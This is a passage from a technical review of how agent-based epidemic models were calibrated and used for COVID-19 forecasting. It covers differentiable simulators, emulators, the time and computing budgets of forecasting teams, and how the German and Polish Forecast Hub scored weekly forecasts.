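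*DEpiABS* (Gao, Li and An, 2026) uses smooth draws for random choices, such as where an agent goes, but handles transmission by adding up expected exposures. An agent that has 30 encounters with infectious people, each with a 1% chance of transmission, accumulates 0.3 exposures. An agent becomes infected when its total exceeds its immune tolerance. Like GradABM, an earlier differentiable simulator, the program stores encounters as a matrix, so it can calculate everyone's exposures at once by multiplication.

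Rules with thresholds need smoothing too. In DEpiABS, an agent dies when the severity of the illness, a, rises above 6. The smooth version is:

```
dead = (a − 6) / (a − 6 + ξ)   if a is above 6, otherwise 0
```

With ξ at 0.01, an agent with a severity of 6.5 counts as 98% dead. Gao and colleagues keep the curve for death steep because it matters whether an agent is alive. They use more gradual curves for behaviour because real people don't all change their plans at the same level of risk.

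A run of DEpiABS with 1,000 agents over 30 days takes 1.4 seconds, at least 200 times faster than the unoptimised version of the same model. This is still only about 21,000 person-days per second, compared with 7 million for Covasim on one laptop core. DEpiABS simulates more behaviour, including savings, shopping and missed work, but its advantage is its gradients, not its speed. The matrix also has an entry for every pair of agents, so it grows from a million entries for 1,000 agents to a trillion for a million agents.

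Gao and colleagues therefore simulate just 500 agents to represent whole counties, then stretch and shift the simulated curve to match the mean and standard deviation of the real data used for calibration. This keeps the shape of the simulated epidemic but discards its size, so a wave with 5 deaths and one with 50 become identical if they have the same shape.

They compared the two simulators' forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in ten Massachusetts counties and of flu-like illness in the state. The error below is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the observed values.

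| Model | Error, COVID-19 deaths | Error, flu-like illness |
|---|---|---|
| GradABM, no extra data | 2.39 | 0.88 |
| GradABM with a neural network and local data | 1.15 | 0.50 |
| GradABM with a neural network and data from all counties | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| DEpiABS | 0.92 | 0.32 |

On this measure, a forecast of zero deaths every time would score exactly 1. Both simulators were therefore only slightly better than that forecast, although they did much better on flu.

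The comparison between GradABM and DEpiABS is also doubtful. Gao and colleagues report the mean absolute error as well, and dividing it by the error in the table should give the average observed value. For COVID-19 deaths, this value is about 31 for all three versions of GradABM but 14 for DEpiABS. Either the forecasts cover different data or the team averaged the counties differently, so DEpiABS's small lead may not be real.

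### Counting the training runs

Reported speedups often exclude the time spent generating training data and training the model. Korzin, Koshkareva and Leonenko (2025) are unusual in reporting both in *Integrating Machine Learning with Hybrid and Surrogate Models to Accelerate Multiscale Modeling*. Their neural-network emulator of an epidemic among 100,000 people runs up to 68,000 times faster than the original model and took less than 10 minutes to train, but generating the training data took about 80 CPU-hours.

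| Study | Original runs beforehand | Cost of those runs | Cost afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Gara and colleagues, Covasim | 5,300, including the final checks | 44 hours of computing | Minutes for each search of the grid |
| Robertson and colleagues, CityCOVID | 35,000 | About 455,000 core-hours | 45 minutes on a laptop |
| McKinley and colleagues | 2,500 runs of a particle filter | About 12,000 node-hours | Emulation on ordinary desktop computers |
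| Korzin and colleagues | 72,000 for each of two networks | About 80 CPU-hours | Under 10 minutes of training |
| Najafzadehkhoei and colleagues | Not reported | Not reported | 2.35 seconds per calibration |
| Gao and colleagues, DEpiABS | None | None | 1.4 seconds per run of 1,000 agents |

Training the CityCOVID emulators took more runs of the original model than the calibration they replaced, which used about 32,000. That calibration was also used to decide which four parameters to vary and over what ranges. *Bayesian calibration of stochastic agent based model via random forest* reports that the emulator gave similar results with a fraction of the computation, but this is true only of the search after training. The emulator needs far less computation than running a 50,000-step Markov chain on CityCOVID itself, but the first time it is used, it saves none compared with the ABC calibration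 that the city had already used.

An emulator or a direct-estimation network saves time overall when it is reused often enough to make up for the time spent training it. The network of Najafzadehkhoei and colleagues saves 75 seconds per calibration. If its training had taken ten hours, it would need 480 calibrations to save that much time. A health agency that refits a model for every county each week would reach that number quickly, while a team studying one city might never reach it. With a slower simulator, the network would save more time per calibration, but the training runs would also take longer.

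History matching reduces the number of simulation runs needed by concentrating them on parameter values that could plausibly fit the data. McKinley and colleagues argue that, with many parameters, a neural network trained in advance on the whole parameter space needs a very large number of runs to be accurate everywhere, including in regions that the first wave of history matching would have discarded.

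### When a new variant or policy arrives

An emulator can be reused only while the epidemic stays within the range of its training runs. The CityCOVID emulators were trained on runs with hourly infection probabilities between 0.046 and 0.069. If the original virus had a probability of 0.06, a variant 50% more transmissible would have 0.09, which is outside that range.

The two emulators would fail in different ways. A random forest averages its training results, so it can't predict an epidemic larger than any in its training runs. Its prediction for 0.09 would be much like its prediction for 0.069. In the Gaussian process formula, every K shrinks towards zero far from the training runs, and so does the prediction. The Gaussian process could eventually forecast fewer deaths from a more infectious virus. A careful user could spot the problem because the standard deviation would grow at the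 same time, but Robertson and colleagues use only the average prediction in their calibration.

A direct-estimation network gives no warning when it is applied to conditions outside its training range. Najafzadehkhoei and colleagues trained theirs on populations of 5,000 to 10,000, with between 1% and 40% of people infected at the start. Utah has more than 3 million residents, and very few of them had the virus in early March 2020, but the network still returned plausible parameters.

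If a new variant appears, modellers can add it to a differentiable simulator and run the search again, because the simulator has no training range. However, they have to write the new rules in a smooth form. The more accurate versions of GradABM also include neural networks trained on past data, which may need retraining.

New policies are a problem for emulators even when the virus stays the same, because an emulator accepts only the inputs it was built with. Korzin and colleagues' emulator takes a single transmission rate for the whole outbreak, so it can represent a quarantine that began before the first case but not one that starts in week six. Adding the quarantine's start date and strength as inputs would require new training runs for many combinations of the two.

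Retraining an emulator for Covasim is quick. A first wave of 1,250 runs takes about 10 hours on one core, or half an hour on 20. For CityCOVID, 35,000 new runs would take almost two days on 10,000 cores. When the epidemic changes, emulators therefore take longest to update for the models that need them most.

It is safer to find the parameters with the emulator and then test policies in the original simulator. O'Gara and colleagues did this when they used Covasim to test what would have happened if King County had rapidly expanded testing and contact tracing in June 2020. Their emulators hadn't been trained on such a policy, but this didn't matter because Covasim already had rules for it. A few hundred runs with the fitted parameters are practical even for a slow model.

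Korzin and colleagues also tried a hybrid method that can work without training runs. It simulates individuals until 5% of the population is infectious, then switches to SEIR equations with a transmission rate estimated from the simulation so far. A user can change that rate partway through to represent a lockdown. The method only halved the average running time, and it did poorly on small outbreaks, where too few people were infected for the equations to be a good approximation.

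## Meeting a forecasting deadline

How fast a model has to run depends on when the forecast is due. The German and Polish Forecast Hub collected weekly predictions of COVID-19 cases and deaths. Research groups could use data published up to 11.59 p.m. on Monday and had to submit their forecasts by 3 p.m. on Tuesday, so a group that waited for the last of Monday's data had 15 hours. According to *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, groups had to give 23 quantiles each for cases and deaths, one to four weeks ahead.

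The UVA-EpiHiper team, which made longer scenario projections, usually had between three days and two weeks. Chen and colleagues write that the team had to gather data, calibrate the model, design and run the simulations, and analyse the results for policymakers in that time. If they found an error, they might have to start again. A model works in real time if its users can do all this before the deadline, with data recent enough to be useful.

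Old data make forecasting harder even when the forecast arrives on time. The German and Polish hub ended its weeks on Saturday, so its "one-week" forecast extended only five days past Monday. A group whose data were a week old had to predict 12 days ahead for the same forecast.

### A time budget for one forecast

Suppose a team needs 900 runs to refit its model and 600 to make the forecast. It allows two hours to collect and clean the data and another two to check the results. The table compares a model that takes one minute per run on a single core with one that takes 100 core-hours per run. The slower model splits each run across 100 cores, so each run takes an hour, and 15,000 cores can process 150 runs at once.

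| Step | One minute per run, 32 cores | 100 core-hours per run, 15,000 cores |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting and cleaning data | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Refitting, 900 runs | 28 minutes | 6 hours |
| Forecasting, 600 runs | 19 minutes | 4 hours |
| Checking | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Total | 4 hours 47 minutes | 14 hours |

Both models meet the 15-hour deadline. The slow one finishes an hour early, while the fast one leaves enough time to repeat the whole process twice if a health ministry corrects its figures. With 1,000 cores instead of 15,000, the slow model's runs would take 150 hours, and the data would be more than six days old when the forecast was ready.

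Murgai and colleagues give the figure of 100 core-hours per run for CityCOVID. At the more likely 13 core-hours per run, the same 1,500 runs would need about 2,000 cores for ten hours, which is still far more than most health departments own.

### The argument that agent-based models are too slow

Murgai and colleagues conclude that agent-based models remain inaccessible to most local public health agencies. Najafzadehkhoei and colleagues make a related point about calibration, whose speed can determine whether anyone can use a model for real-time forecasting. Spelled out in full, the argument has four premises:

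1. A forecaster must refit the model often, because the epidemic keeps changing.
2. Each refit takes many runs.
3. Each run is expensive.
4. The forecaster can't get enough computing before the deadline.

If all four are true, the forecast will be late or the team will have to skip steps. Gao and colleagues note that modellers often omit formal calibration because of the computing it requires.

The computing demands in the first three premises multiply, so a team can meet its deadline by reducing any one of them or by using more computers. Teams that met regular deadlines during the pandemic did so in different ways.

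### Refitting as data arrive

The case for frequent refitting looks strong, because behaviour, policies and variants all changed within months. *Dynamic calibration with approximate Bayesian computation for a microsimulation of disease spread* (*Scientific Reports*, 2023) tested it on past data, using a model of about 800,000 residents of Devon, in south-west England. The researchers worked as if the first wave were still under way. They fitted the model to the first two weeks of data, from 16 March 2020, and forecast the next nine weeks. Then they added two more weeks of data, refitted and forecast again, until they had made seven forecasts.

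Each refit adjusted seven parameters. Four were the risks of infection in shops, workplaces, primary schools and secondary schools, relative to the risk at home. The other three were the infectiousness of presymptomatic, symptomatic and asymptomatic people. The team used approximate Bayesian computation, with ten rounds of 100 accepted parameter sets, so each refit took at least 1,000 runs and probably several times that. They refitted the model every two weeks, partly because doing so more often would have taken too much computing.

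The forecasts improved, but unevenly. The table gives the continuous ranked probability score for each nine-week forecast, where lower is better.

| Days of data used | Score |
|---|---|
| 14 | 4,119 |
| 28 | 1,273 |
| 42 | 2,457 |
| 56 | 1,903 |
| 70 | 1,266 |
| 84 | 1,316 |
| 98 | 1,368 |

Most of the gain came from the first refit. The researchers think the second forecast did well partly by luck, because its predicted infections rose too quickly and then happened to level off at about the right number. The last three forecasts were also easier to make, because the real curve had flattened by around day 60. The results are good evidence against relying on a single early fit, but much weaker evidence that refitting every two weeks is worth the computing time.

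The spread of the forecasts also narrowed, but some of that narrowing may be artificial. Each refit started from the previous results and simulated the same early weeks again. If the comparison with the data included those weeks, the early data counted several times, which would make the parameters look more certain than they were. The researchers also corrected the case counts for missed infections using month-by-month estimates, which a team working in March 2020 would have had to guess.

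Restarting from day 1 also wasted computing. Over the seven refits, the simulations for one parameter set covered 14 + 28 + … + 98 = 392 days, whereas continuing from a saved simulation each time would have covered 98. The waste grows with the length of the pandemic. After two years of fortnightly refits, a single run would have to simulate 728 days to use the latest 14 days of data.

### Why it is hard to correct the agents

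When new readings arrive, weather forecasters correct their model's current state instead of rerunning the model from the start, a method called data assimilation. The Devon team wanted to do the same, but they updated only the parameters because the data describe totals and the model consists of individuals.

Suppose a simulated town of 1,000 people has 20 infectious residents and nobody is immune yet, but the latest tests suggest that the real number is 30. The program has to infect ten of the other 980 agents, and there are about 2 × 10²³ ways to choose them. Every choice gives the right total, but different choices lead to different epidemics. If the ten live with people who are already infectious, few more people are exposed at home. If each lives in a different uninfected household of four, 30 more are exposed. The program must also assign each of the ten an infection date, which determines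 when they become infectious and might need a hospital bed.

Correcting the number of infections downwards is even more awkward, because if the program deletes an agent's infection, it also needs a rule for the people that agent has already infected.

The Devon paper describes an earlier attempt at this problem that used a Kalman filter, a standard way of weighing a prediction against a new measurement. The developers used the filter to correct the total number of infected agents, then changed individual agents until they matched the corrected total. But the Devon researchers judged in 2023 that full data assimilation was not yet possible for a disease model with thousands or millions of agents. Without it, a model can't easily take account of a new cluster in one neighbourhood, because changing a citywide parameter won't place the infections there.

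### Fewer runs in Austria and North Carolina

Refitting a model takes far fewer runs if only one or two parameters need new values. In Austria, three research groups gave the government a joint forecast every week from April 2020. One of their models was agent-based, with an agent for every inhabitant. *Supporting COVID-19 policy-making with a predictive epidemiological multi-model warning system* (Bicher, Zuba and colleagues, 2022) describes how this model met the weekly deadline.

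Each week the agent-based team refitted the model to the last 21 days of confirmed cases, after adjusting the final week for tests that laboratories had not yet reported. They used a form of bisection, which tries a value in the middle of the plausible range, checks whether the simulated epidemic is too large or too small, and discards half the range. Ten steps narrow the range about a thousandfold. This works only when the team knows whether to raise or lower each parameter, so it would not have found the seven values in the Devon study. Bisection can be enough for a short forecast that continues the recent trend.

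The team then averaged eight runs. They calculated that, with so many agents, eight runs would put the average within 1% of its true value with 95% confidence. Eight runs are far too few to estimate the 97.5% quantile, which normally takes hundreds. But the consortium set the limits around its new forecast using the errors in its own earlier forecasts, so it didn't need the simulation to estimate uncertainty.

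Setting the limits from past errors takes little computing, and it is sensible because those errors reflect wrong parameters and missing mechanisms as well as chance. But it requires a record of past forecasts, which nobody has in the first weeks of a pandemic. The limits also widen only after forecasts have gone wrong. In October 2020 the consortium badly underestimated the second wave, and its intervals grew much wider in the weeks that followed.

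On 30 October the consortium predicted that the number of COVID-19 patients in intensive care would rise from 263 to 681 within 15 days, enough to fill about a third of all intensive care beds. The forecast reached the government in time for the health minister to cite it when he called for a second lockdown. The agent-based model was only partly responsible for the forecast, because the published figures combined its results with those of two much simpler models.

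North Carolina's forecasters avoided most of the refitting. Rhea, Hadley and colleagues (2021) report in *Model Input and Optimization* that they produced 31 weekly forecasts of hospital demand between May and December 2020, each covering the next 30 days and finished within a day. Their model had more than 10.4 million agents, who moved between the community, 114 hospitals and 421 nursing homes. The number of infections came from ordinary SEIR models, one for each county, rather than from contact between agents. The agent-based model then simulated who was infected, how ill they became and which beds they occupied.

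With this division of labour, faster models did the slow part of the work, which was matching the epidemic curve. However, it also removed one of the main reasons for simulating individuals, because users could not estimate the effect of closing schools by removing the contacts at school. The team instead ran the model with a range of reproduction numbers.

A full set of simulations at first took about 20 hours, nearly all of the one-day turnaround. Once the team had time to work on the problem, it made the code more efficient, which cut a single run from about 100 seconds to 28. It also moved the work to cloud computers, which cut the time for a full set to 15 minutes.

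### Starting from a snapshot of immunity

The computing time for a run also depends on how much of the past it has to simulate. By March 2022 the American epidemic was about 26 months old. To project the following year, the EpiHiper team started in February 2022 rather than simulating every wave since the first cases of early 2020. A calibration run that covers one or two months simulates about 4% to 8% as many days as one that covers all 26.

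Chen and colleagues had to estimate how immune everyone was on the starting date. They divided the confirmed cases in each county and age group by the share of infections that testing had detected. For example, if a group had 10,000 confirmed cases and testing had found a quarter of all infections, about 40,000 infections had occurred. They allowed for repeat infections, calculated how many people had since lost some protection, and did the same for vaccinations. Every agent then started as fully susceptible, immune from a past infection, protected by vaccination, or partly immune.

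The program used the next two to four weeks of data to create the first infections, infecting agents at the rate implied by the case counts so that the simulated epidemic was already trending in the right direction. The team then used a further two to four weeks of data to calibrate a single parameter, transmissibility, to each state's daily infections. This parameter had to account for all recent changes that affected the whole population, including new variants and shifts in the general level of caution.

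Influenza modellers have long worked this way, because nobody can trace seasonal flu back to its first cases. But mistakes about the past become part of the starting point. If testing had found a fifth of infections instead of a quarter, the group in the example would have had 50,000 infections, and the model would start with too little immunity. Calibration could hide the mistake by lowering transmissibility until the model matched the recent curve. The two errors would cancel for a few weeks, then stop cancelling as the number of susceptible people in the simulation fell.

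### Nightly runs in Virginia

Some teams solved the problem with more computers. *Scalable Epidemiological Workflows to Support COVID-19 Planning and Response*, by Machi, Bhattacharya and colleagues, describes how a University of Virginia team ran between 5,000 and 17,900 EpiHiper simulations a night in 2020. For more than four months, the team had sole use of a Pittsburgh supercomputer with over 20,000 cores from 10 p.m. to 8 a.m.

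Each of these simulations covered one state or Washington, DC, so it took 51 of them to cover the country once. The two main tasks looked like this:

| Task | Combinations of settings | Replicates | Simulations for 51 regions | Raw output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 300 | 1 | 15,300 | 5 terabytes |
| Projection | 12 | 15 | 9,180 | 1 terabyte |

A busy night of 17,900 simulations therefore equalled about 350 runs of the whole country. Ten hours on 20,160 cores is about 200,000 core-hours, so a state run averaged at most about 11 core-hours. The slow model in the time budget above would barely have fitted within that limit.

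The work began and ended on the university's own, smaller computing cluster. Staff prepared the settings there during the day and started the transfer to Pittsburgh by hand. The Pittsburgh machine ran the simulations overnight, reduced terabytes of individual records to a few gigabytes of county totals, and sent the totals back. The team could not do everything in one place because some of the purchased data had to stay in Virginia, due to licences and the time needed to move them.

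Public health experts then checked the results for anything implausible, and the team might have to recalibrate the model if they found a problem. A cycle of calibration and projection took about six days, so the simulations took up only a small part of that time.

Better scheduling nearly doubled the work the team could run in a night, with no new hardware. State simulations differ greatly in size, and the first scheduler stopped filling a batch as soon as the next job did not fit. This left many cores idle, and they were busy for only 44% to 56% of their allotted time. A better method filled the gaps with smaller jobs, which raised the typical figure to about 97%.

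The team also divided each state's contact network among processors in advance and stored the result. Dividing California's network took over an hour, while a simulation usually took 5 to 15 minutes. Runs that simulated tracing the contacts of contacts took almost four times as long, so the team could answer far fewer other questions on nights when it studied that policy.

Machi and colleagues delivered weekly updates to state and federal officials for over 30 consecutive weeks, starting on 25 March 2020. This shows that an agent-based model of a whole country can be part of a weekly routine. The team also used a metapopulation model, which required little enough computation to calibrate directly, so the agent-based model may not have met every deadline alone.

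The team also had what they call unprecedented computing support, arranged by a consortium set up for the pandemic. In later work for the US Scenario Modeling Hub, Chen and colleagues faced more ordinary conditions. Demand for supercomputers far exceeded supply, so jobs waited in queues, and maintenance shut machines down, sometimes without warning. They usually spread the work over two or three clusters so that one failure would not make them miss a deadline. The clusters had different processors, storage limits and login rules, and the team had to write their own software, Wormulon, to manage jobs across them.

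*Data-driven scalable pipeline using national agent-based models for real-time pandemic response* describes a more automated version that could complete 400 national replicates in under 33 hours, well within a three-day deadline. In the 15 hours between the German and Polish hub's last data and its deadline, the same system would complete about 180 replicates, with no time left for refitting or checks.

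Murgai and colleagues are right that most local agencies can't get access to this much computing power. But on the 6,400 cores they mention, the CityCOVID calibration, at 420,000 core-hours, would take less than three days of uninterrupted computing.

### Working conditions in Florida

The Florida team had less computing power and fewer staff than the Virginia team. Pillai and colleagues found that each run of the full state, with 20.5 million people, took a few hours and 15 to 20 gigabytes of memory. For many questions they instead used a population modelled on a single county of 375,000 people, about 1/55 of the size, and checked that the results per person stayed much the same. Using the smaller population solved most of the computing problem, but calibration remained difficult.

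The modellers first tried a sequential form of approximate Bayesian computation, which had worked for their earlier dengue model. It matched the timing of the waves, which was easy, but not the number of deaths, which they cared about more. They did not have time to find out why, so they adjusted most of the parameters by hand, then wrote a program to find the level of public caution at two-week intervals.

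The program covered eight weeks of the epidemic at a time and then moved forward. The team rebuilt the model so that it could save its complete state and continue from there instead of restarting from the first day. This avoids the rough estimate of immunity needed when starting from a snapshot, but it works only for a team that has already simulated the earlier waves. The hand-fitted model also did not properly account for parameter uncertainty, which Pillai and colleagues regard as its main weakness.

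Other work kept the team out of the first ten rounds of the US Scenario Modeling Hub. They joined in December 2021 for the eleventh, which covered the new Omicron variant. The hub had set common assumptions about the variant so that teams could compare their results, but those assumptions differed from the Florida model's and disrupted its calibration. The team could not refit the model before the deadline, and their projected wave came later than the real one. They later found a version of the model that reproduced the actual wave, but did not submit it because it broke the hub's rules for the twelfth round.

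### Computing, data or staff

For the teams that have described their work, computing was the easiest of the three shortages to relieve. The North Carolina team rented cloud computers, the Virginia team improved its scheduler, and the Florida team simulated fewer people. No team could simply buy up-to-date infection data. Bicher and colleagues complain that much of the information needed for a good forecast was unavailable or arrived after considerable delay, even though the Austrian consortium had the best official data in the country.

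Florida's data changed while the team were using them. The state published a daily list of individual cases until June 2021 and then stopped. Different hospitals reported to the state on different days. The state's death count was so unreliable that the team switched to excess deaths, the number above what is normal for the time of year. The team had to do more fitting after each change. The EpiHiper team had a similar problem in March 2023, when *The New York Times* stopped collecting the case counts the team used for calibration.

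*Redefining pandemic preparedness* (Nunes, Thommes and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop where modellers from several countries discussed the pandemic. Participants identified the lack of an international framework for sharing data as a major gap, along with a shortage of timely information about behaviour. Some argued that uncertainty about which questions the data should answer had harmed surveillance more than a lack of data. The workshop covered epidemic modelling in general, and a consortium that was building a data platform supported it, so the emphasis on data is unsurprising, but it agrees with what the agent-based teams reported independently.

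Staff time is harder to measure, but all of these accounts mention it. Pillai and colleagues describe trying to do academic research and advise officials at once, "under conditions conducive to neither". They converted the dengue program in a hurry, which left them with two versions that were hard to keep synchronized. They estimate that the US hub had about 200 researchers working on more than a dozen models, and contrast this with the roughly 3,000 authors on a single particle physics experiment.

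These accounts are biased because they come from groups that already had a working model and kept it running. A county health department that looked at the price of computing and chose a spreadsheet would not have written a paper about it, and agent-based models may well have been too slow for such a department. In groups that had a model, a shortage of computing power often led to a shortage of staff, because someone had to shrink the simulated population, add the saved states or move the program to another cluster before the next deadline.

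## How accurate the forecasts were

Teams submitted their predictions to the German and Polish hub by a weekly deadline, so the organisers could compare each prediction with the cases and deaths that followed. That comparison is better evidence of accuracy than a close fit to past data, because a team that already knows the outcome can adjust its model until the curves match, and readers rarely learn how many versions it discarded. The Florida team, for example, found a version that reproduced the Omicron wave only after submitting its projection.

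Testing a model on old data is easier than forecasting live, even when the test is fair. Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues (2021) point out in *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* that live forecasters work under time pressure, with delayed data and incomplete knowledge of testing and restrictions. Researchers can imitate these conditions afterwards, but they still have some benefit of hindsight. The team registered its evaluation plan on 8 October 2020, four days before the first forecasts, so that it couldn't later pick whichever measure favoured a particular model.

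### Scoring one forecast by hand

The hub's main measure was the weighted interval score, which takes account of both the central prediction and the uncertainty around it. Lower scores are better. Each forecast has a median, m, and several intervals. For an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome, y, with probability 1 − α, the interval score is:

```
IS = (u − l)
     + (2/α) × (l − y)   if y is below l
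     + (2/α) × (y − u)   if y is above u
```

The score therefore rises with the width of the interval and with the distance by which it misses. Misses cost more when the interval claims more certainty. Each death outside a 50% interval (α = 0.5) adds 4 points, while each death outside a 95% interval (α = 0.05) adds 40. With N intervals, the full score is:

```
WIS = ( |y − m| + α₁ × IS₁ + … + α_N × IS_N ) / (2N + 1)
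```

The hub used 11 intervals, but this example uses two. Suppose a team forecasts 500 deaths for the next week, with a 50% interval of 440 to 560 and a 95% interval of 320 to 700, and 600 people die.

- The median is off by 100.
- The 50% interval is 120 wide and misses by 40, so its score is 120 + 4 × 40 = 280. Multiplying by α gives 140.
- The 95% interval is 380 wide and contains the outcome, so its score is 380. Multiplying by α gives 19.

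The weighted interval score is (100 + 140 + 19) / 5 = 51.8. The table compares this forecast with two others that have the same median.

| Forecast | Score if 600 people die | Score if 500 people die |
|---|---|---|
| 50% interval 440–560, 95% interval 320–700 | 51.8 | 15.8 |
| 50% interval 490–510, 95% interval 470–530 | 86.6 | 2.6 |
| 500 deaths, with no intervals | 100 | 0 |

Narrow intervals lower the score only when the forecast is close to the observed value. A team gets its best (lowest) average score by reporting its actual uncertainty. For a forecast without intervals, the score is the absolute error.

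The hub also measured interval coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside an interval. Coverage alone is a poor test, because an interval from zero to a million deaths would contain every outcome. It is also imprecise over a few weeks. If the weeks were independent, correct 95% intervals would contain all of 12 weekly outcomes 54% of the time, and eight or fewer only about once in 450 times. A result that low is therefore strong evidence of overconfidence.

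### Poland in the autumn of 2020

The hub's first study covered ten weeks, from 12 October to 19 December 2020, when Poland's second wave rose and fell. Thirteen teams took part, and two of the models were agent-based. Both appear only in the Polish results. MOCOS-agent1 simulates a population built from census data, with testing, contact tracing and quarantine. ICM-agentModel, from the University of Warsaw, assigns agents to places on a map and moves some of them between cities.

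The table gives average weighted interval scores. The fractions in brackets show how many of the 95% intervals contained the outcome. An asterisk marks a team that missed at least one week. For missed weeks, the organisers substituted the worst score of any other model.

| Forecast | Cases, 1 week ahead | Cases, 2 weeks ahead | Deaths, 1 week ahead | Deaths, 2 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOCOS-agent1 (agent-based) | 9,124 (5/10) | 24,976 (3/9) | 147 (10/10) | 272 (8/9) |
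| ICM-agentModel (agent-based) | too few forecasts | too few forecasts | 672* (3/8) | 1,237* (2/7) |
| DELPHI (compartmental) | 23,266* (5/9) | 45,815* (4/8) | 329* (5/9) | 434* (6/8) |
| EpiNow2 (growth rate) | 7,041 (7/10) | 25,308 (6/9) | 261 (7/10) | 781 (4/9) |
| EpiExpert (human judgement) | 9,574 (8/10) | 24,980 (6/9) | 176 (10/10) | 374 (8/9) |
| Baseline: no change | 18,119 (9/10) | 35,107 (6/9) | 275 (10/10) | 529 (7/9) |
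| Baseline: recent trend continues | 11,917 (10/10) | 34,212 (7/9) | 286 (8/10) | 702 (7/9) |
| Median ensemble | 8,862 (9/10) | 24,620 (6/9) | 148 (10/10) | 289 (9/9) |

The ensemble takes the median of the teams' predictions at each quantile. On deaths, MOCOS-agent1 did about as well as the ensemble, and its score was little more than half that of the no-change baseline. On cases, its score was also close to the ensemble's, but its 95% intervals missed half of the outcomes one week ahead and two-thirds of them two weeks ahead. The 50% intervals of its death forecasts contained nine of ten outcomes, so they were probably too wide.

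ICM-agentModel scored more than twice as badly as the no-change baseline on deaths. The scores substituted for two weeks without a forecast account for part of this, but the outcome also fell outside the model's 95% interval in five of the eight one-week forecasts it did make.

Bracher and colleagues found no clear sign that any class of model did better than the others, and scores varied widely within each class. Human judgement worked well just after the trend changed, while growth-rate models tended to overshoot.

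Volunteers entered the human forecasts in a web application. *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* reports that a typical forecast combined the predictions of six people. From October 2020 to March 2021, across both countries, their two-week forecasts scored 11% better than an ensemble of the other teams' models for cases but 26% worse for deaths. Reported cases rise before deaths do, and a model may be better than a person at estimating how many deaths will follow and when.

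Some differences between teams had little to do with epidemiology. On 24 November, the Polish authorities added 22,000 cases from earlier weeks to their records. The MOCOS team and another Polish team, MIMUW, allowed for this in their forecasts, while other teams did not.

### Poland in early 2021

*National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2022) evaluated 12 more weekly forecasts, made from 11 January to 29 March 2021. By then the Alpha variant was replacing the original virus, while restrictions stayed fairly stable until late March. The brackets again give the coverage of the 95% intervals, and the asterisks mark substituted scores.

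| Forecast | Cases, 1 week ahead | Cases, 2 weeks ahead | Deaths, 1 week ahead | Deaths, 2 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOCOS-agent1 (agent-based) | 4,978 (67%) | 11,380 (67%) | 132 (100%) | 149 (100%) |
| ICM-agentModel (agent-based) | 15,824* (91%) | 18,098* (100%) | 294* (100%) | 507* (100%) |
| MIMUW (compartmental) | 4,028 (83%) | 15,347 (33%) | 224 (17%) | 267 (0%) |
| DELPHI (compartmental) | 12,912* (90%) | 33,033* (70%) | 244* (100%) | 296* (100%) |
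| EpiNow2 (growth rate) | 5,906 (92%) | 22,098 (83%) | 119 (100%) | 228 (100%) |
| EpiExpert (human judgement) | 4,553 (92%) | 17,408 (67%) | 137 (92%) | 181 (83%) |
| Baseline: no change | 9,736 (83%) | 22,709 (42%) | 167 (92%) | 275 (67%) |
| Baseline: recent trend continues | 5,992 (92%) | 22,165 (58%) | 190 (83%) | 284 (83%) |
| Median ensemble | 4,403 (100%) | 16,241 (83%) | 103 (100%) | 137 (100%) |

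MOCOS-agent1 had by far the best score for cases two weeks ahead, 30% below the ensemble's and half that of the no-change baseline (lower is better). One week ahead, its median forecast was off by an average of 5,173 cases, compared with 7,130 for the ensemble. The ensemble still scored better at one week because the MOCOS intervals were too narrow and missed a third of the outcomes.

Bracher and colleagues write that both agent-based models did considerably better than the ensemble on longer-range case forecasts. At two weeks, only MOCOS-agent1 did. ICM-agentModel scored somewhat worse than the ensemble, but its coverage figures imply that it had no forecast for one of the 12 weeks, and the score substituted for that week could account for the gap. One week ahead, ICM-agentModel did worse than the no-change baseline.

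The study also scored forecasts for Poland's 16 provinces, where geographical detail ought to be most useful. The ensemble's forecasts of cases one week ahead had an average score of 385, better than the no-change baseline's 647. But none of the three individual models in that comparison was agent-based.

### Predicting the peak

Poland's third wave peaked in the week ending 3 April 2021. On 22 March, most models and the ensemble predicted that cases would keep rising, but both agent-based models correctly predicted a downturn. Their developers later explained that they had expected the government to tighten restrictions and had allowed for possible seasonal effects. On 27 March, the government closed daycare centres, hair salons and sports facilities, among other measures.

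Bracher and colleagues attribute the two models' good relative performance on longer-range forecasts largely to this success. MOCOS-agent1's good two-week result therefore depends heavily on a few forecasts around a single peak. Easter fell on the same weekend, which also makes the case counts less reliable.

Forecasts would be most useful at such turning points, but judging models only by them rewards models that predict a change every week. ITWW-county_repro, which extrapolates recent trends county by county, was the only model whose 15 February forecast predicted Germany's third wave, before the national figures had turned. But it had also predicted upturns earlier in the decline that didn't happen. In Poland it was again the first to predict the rise, this time without earlier false alarms, yet its average score for cases one week ahead was 17,364, far worse than the score for assuming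 no change.

### Two evaluations of single models

The Warsaw team evaluated its model, also called pDyn, on a later wave. *Forecasting SARS-CoV-2 epidemic dynamic in Poland with the pDyn agent-based model* (Niedzielewski, Bartczuk and colleagues, 2024) compares a forecast from 28 October 2021 with the Delta wave that peaked about a month later. The simulation had about 38 million agents, one for each resident.

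| Outcome | Predicted peak | Actual peak | Error in height | Days too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cases per day | 25,770 | 24,120 | 7% | 6 |
| Occupied hospital beds | 41,315 | 23,520 | 76% | 2 |
| Occupied intensive care beds | 5,311 | 2,115 | 151% | 7 |
| Reported deaths per day | 889 | 443 | 101% | 4 |
| Excess deaths per day | 889 | 845 | 5% | 11 |

The forecast date of the peak was within a week of the actual date, more than a month ahead, which is a good result. The forecast height of the case peak was also close, at 7% too high, but the predicted wave lasted too long. It spent 68 days above half its maximum, 51% longer than the actual 45. Since the team fitted both waves with the same bell-shaped curve, these two errors imply about 61% too many cases in total. Niedzielewski and colleagues attribute the error in duration partly to reduced testing over Christmas.

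The pDyn paper defends its hospital figures by saying that the model estimates how many people need a bed rather than how many occupy one. Planners could reasonably want that number, but nobody measured it, so the defence is hard to check. The comparison with excess deaths is more persuasive, because official counts probably missed many COVID-19 deaths.

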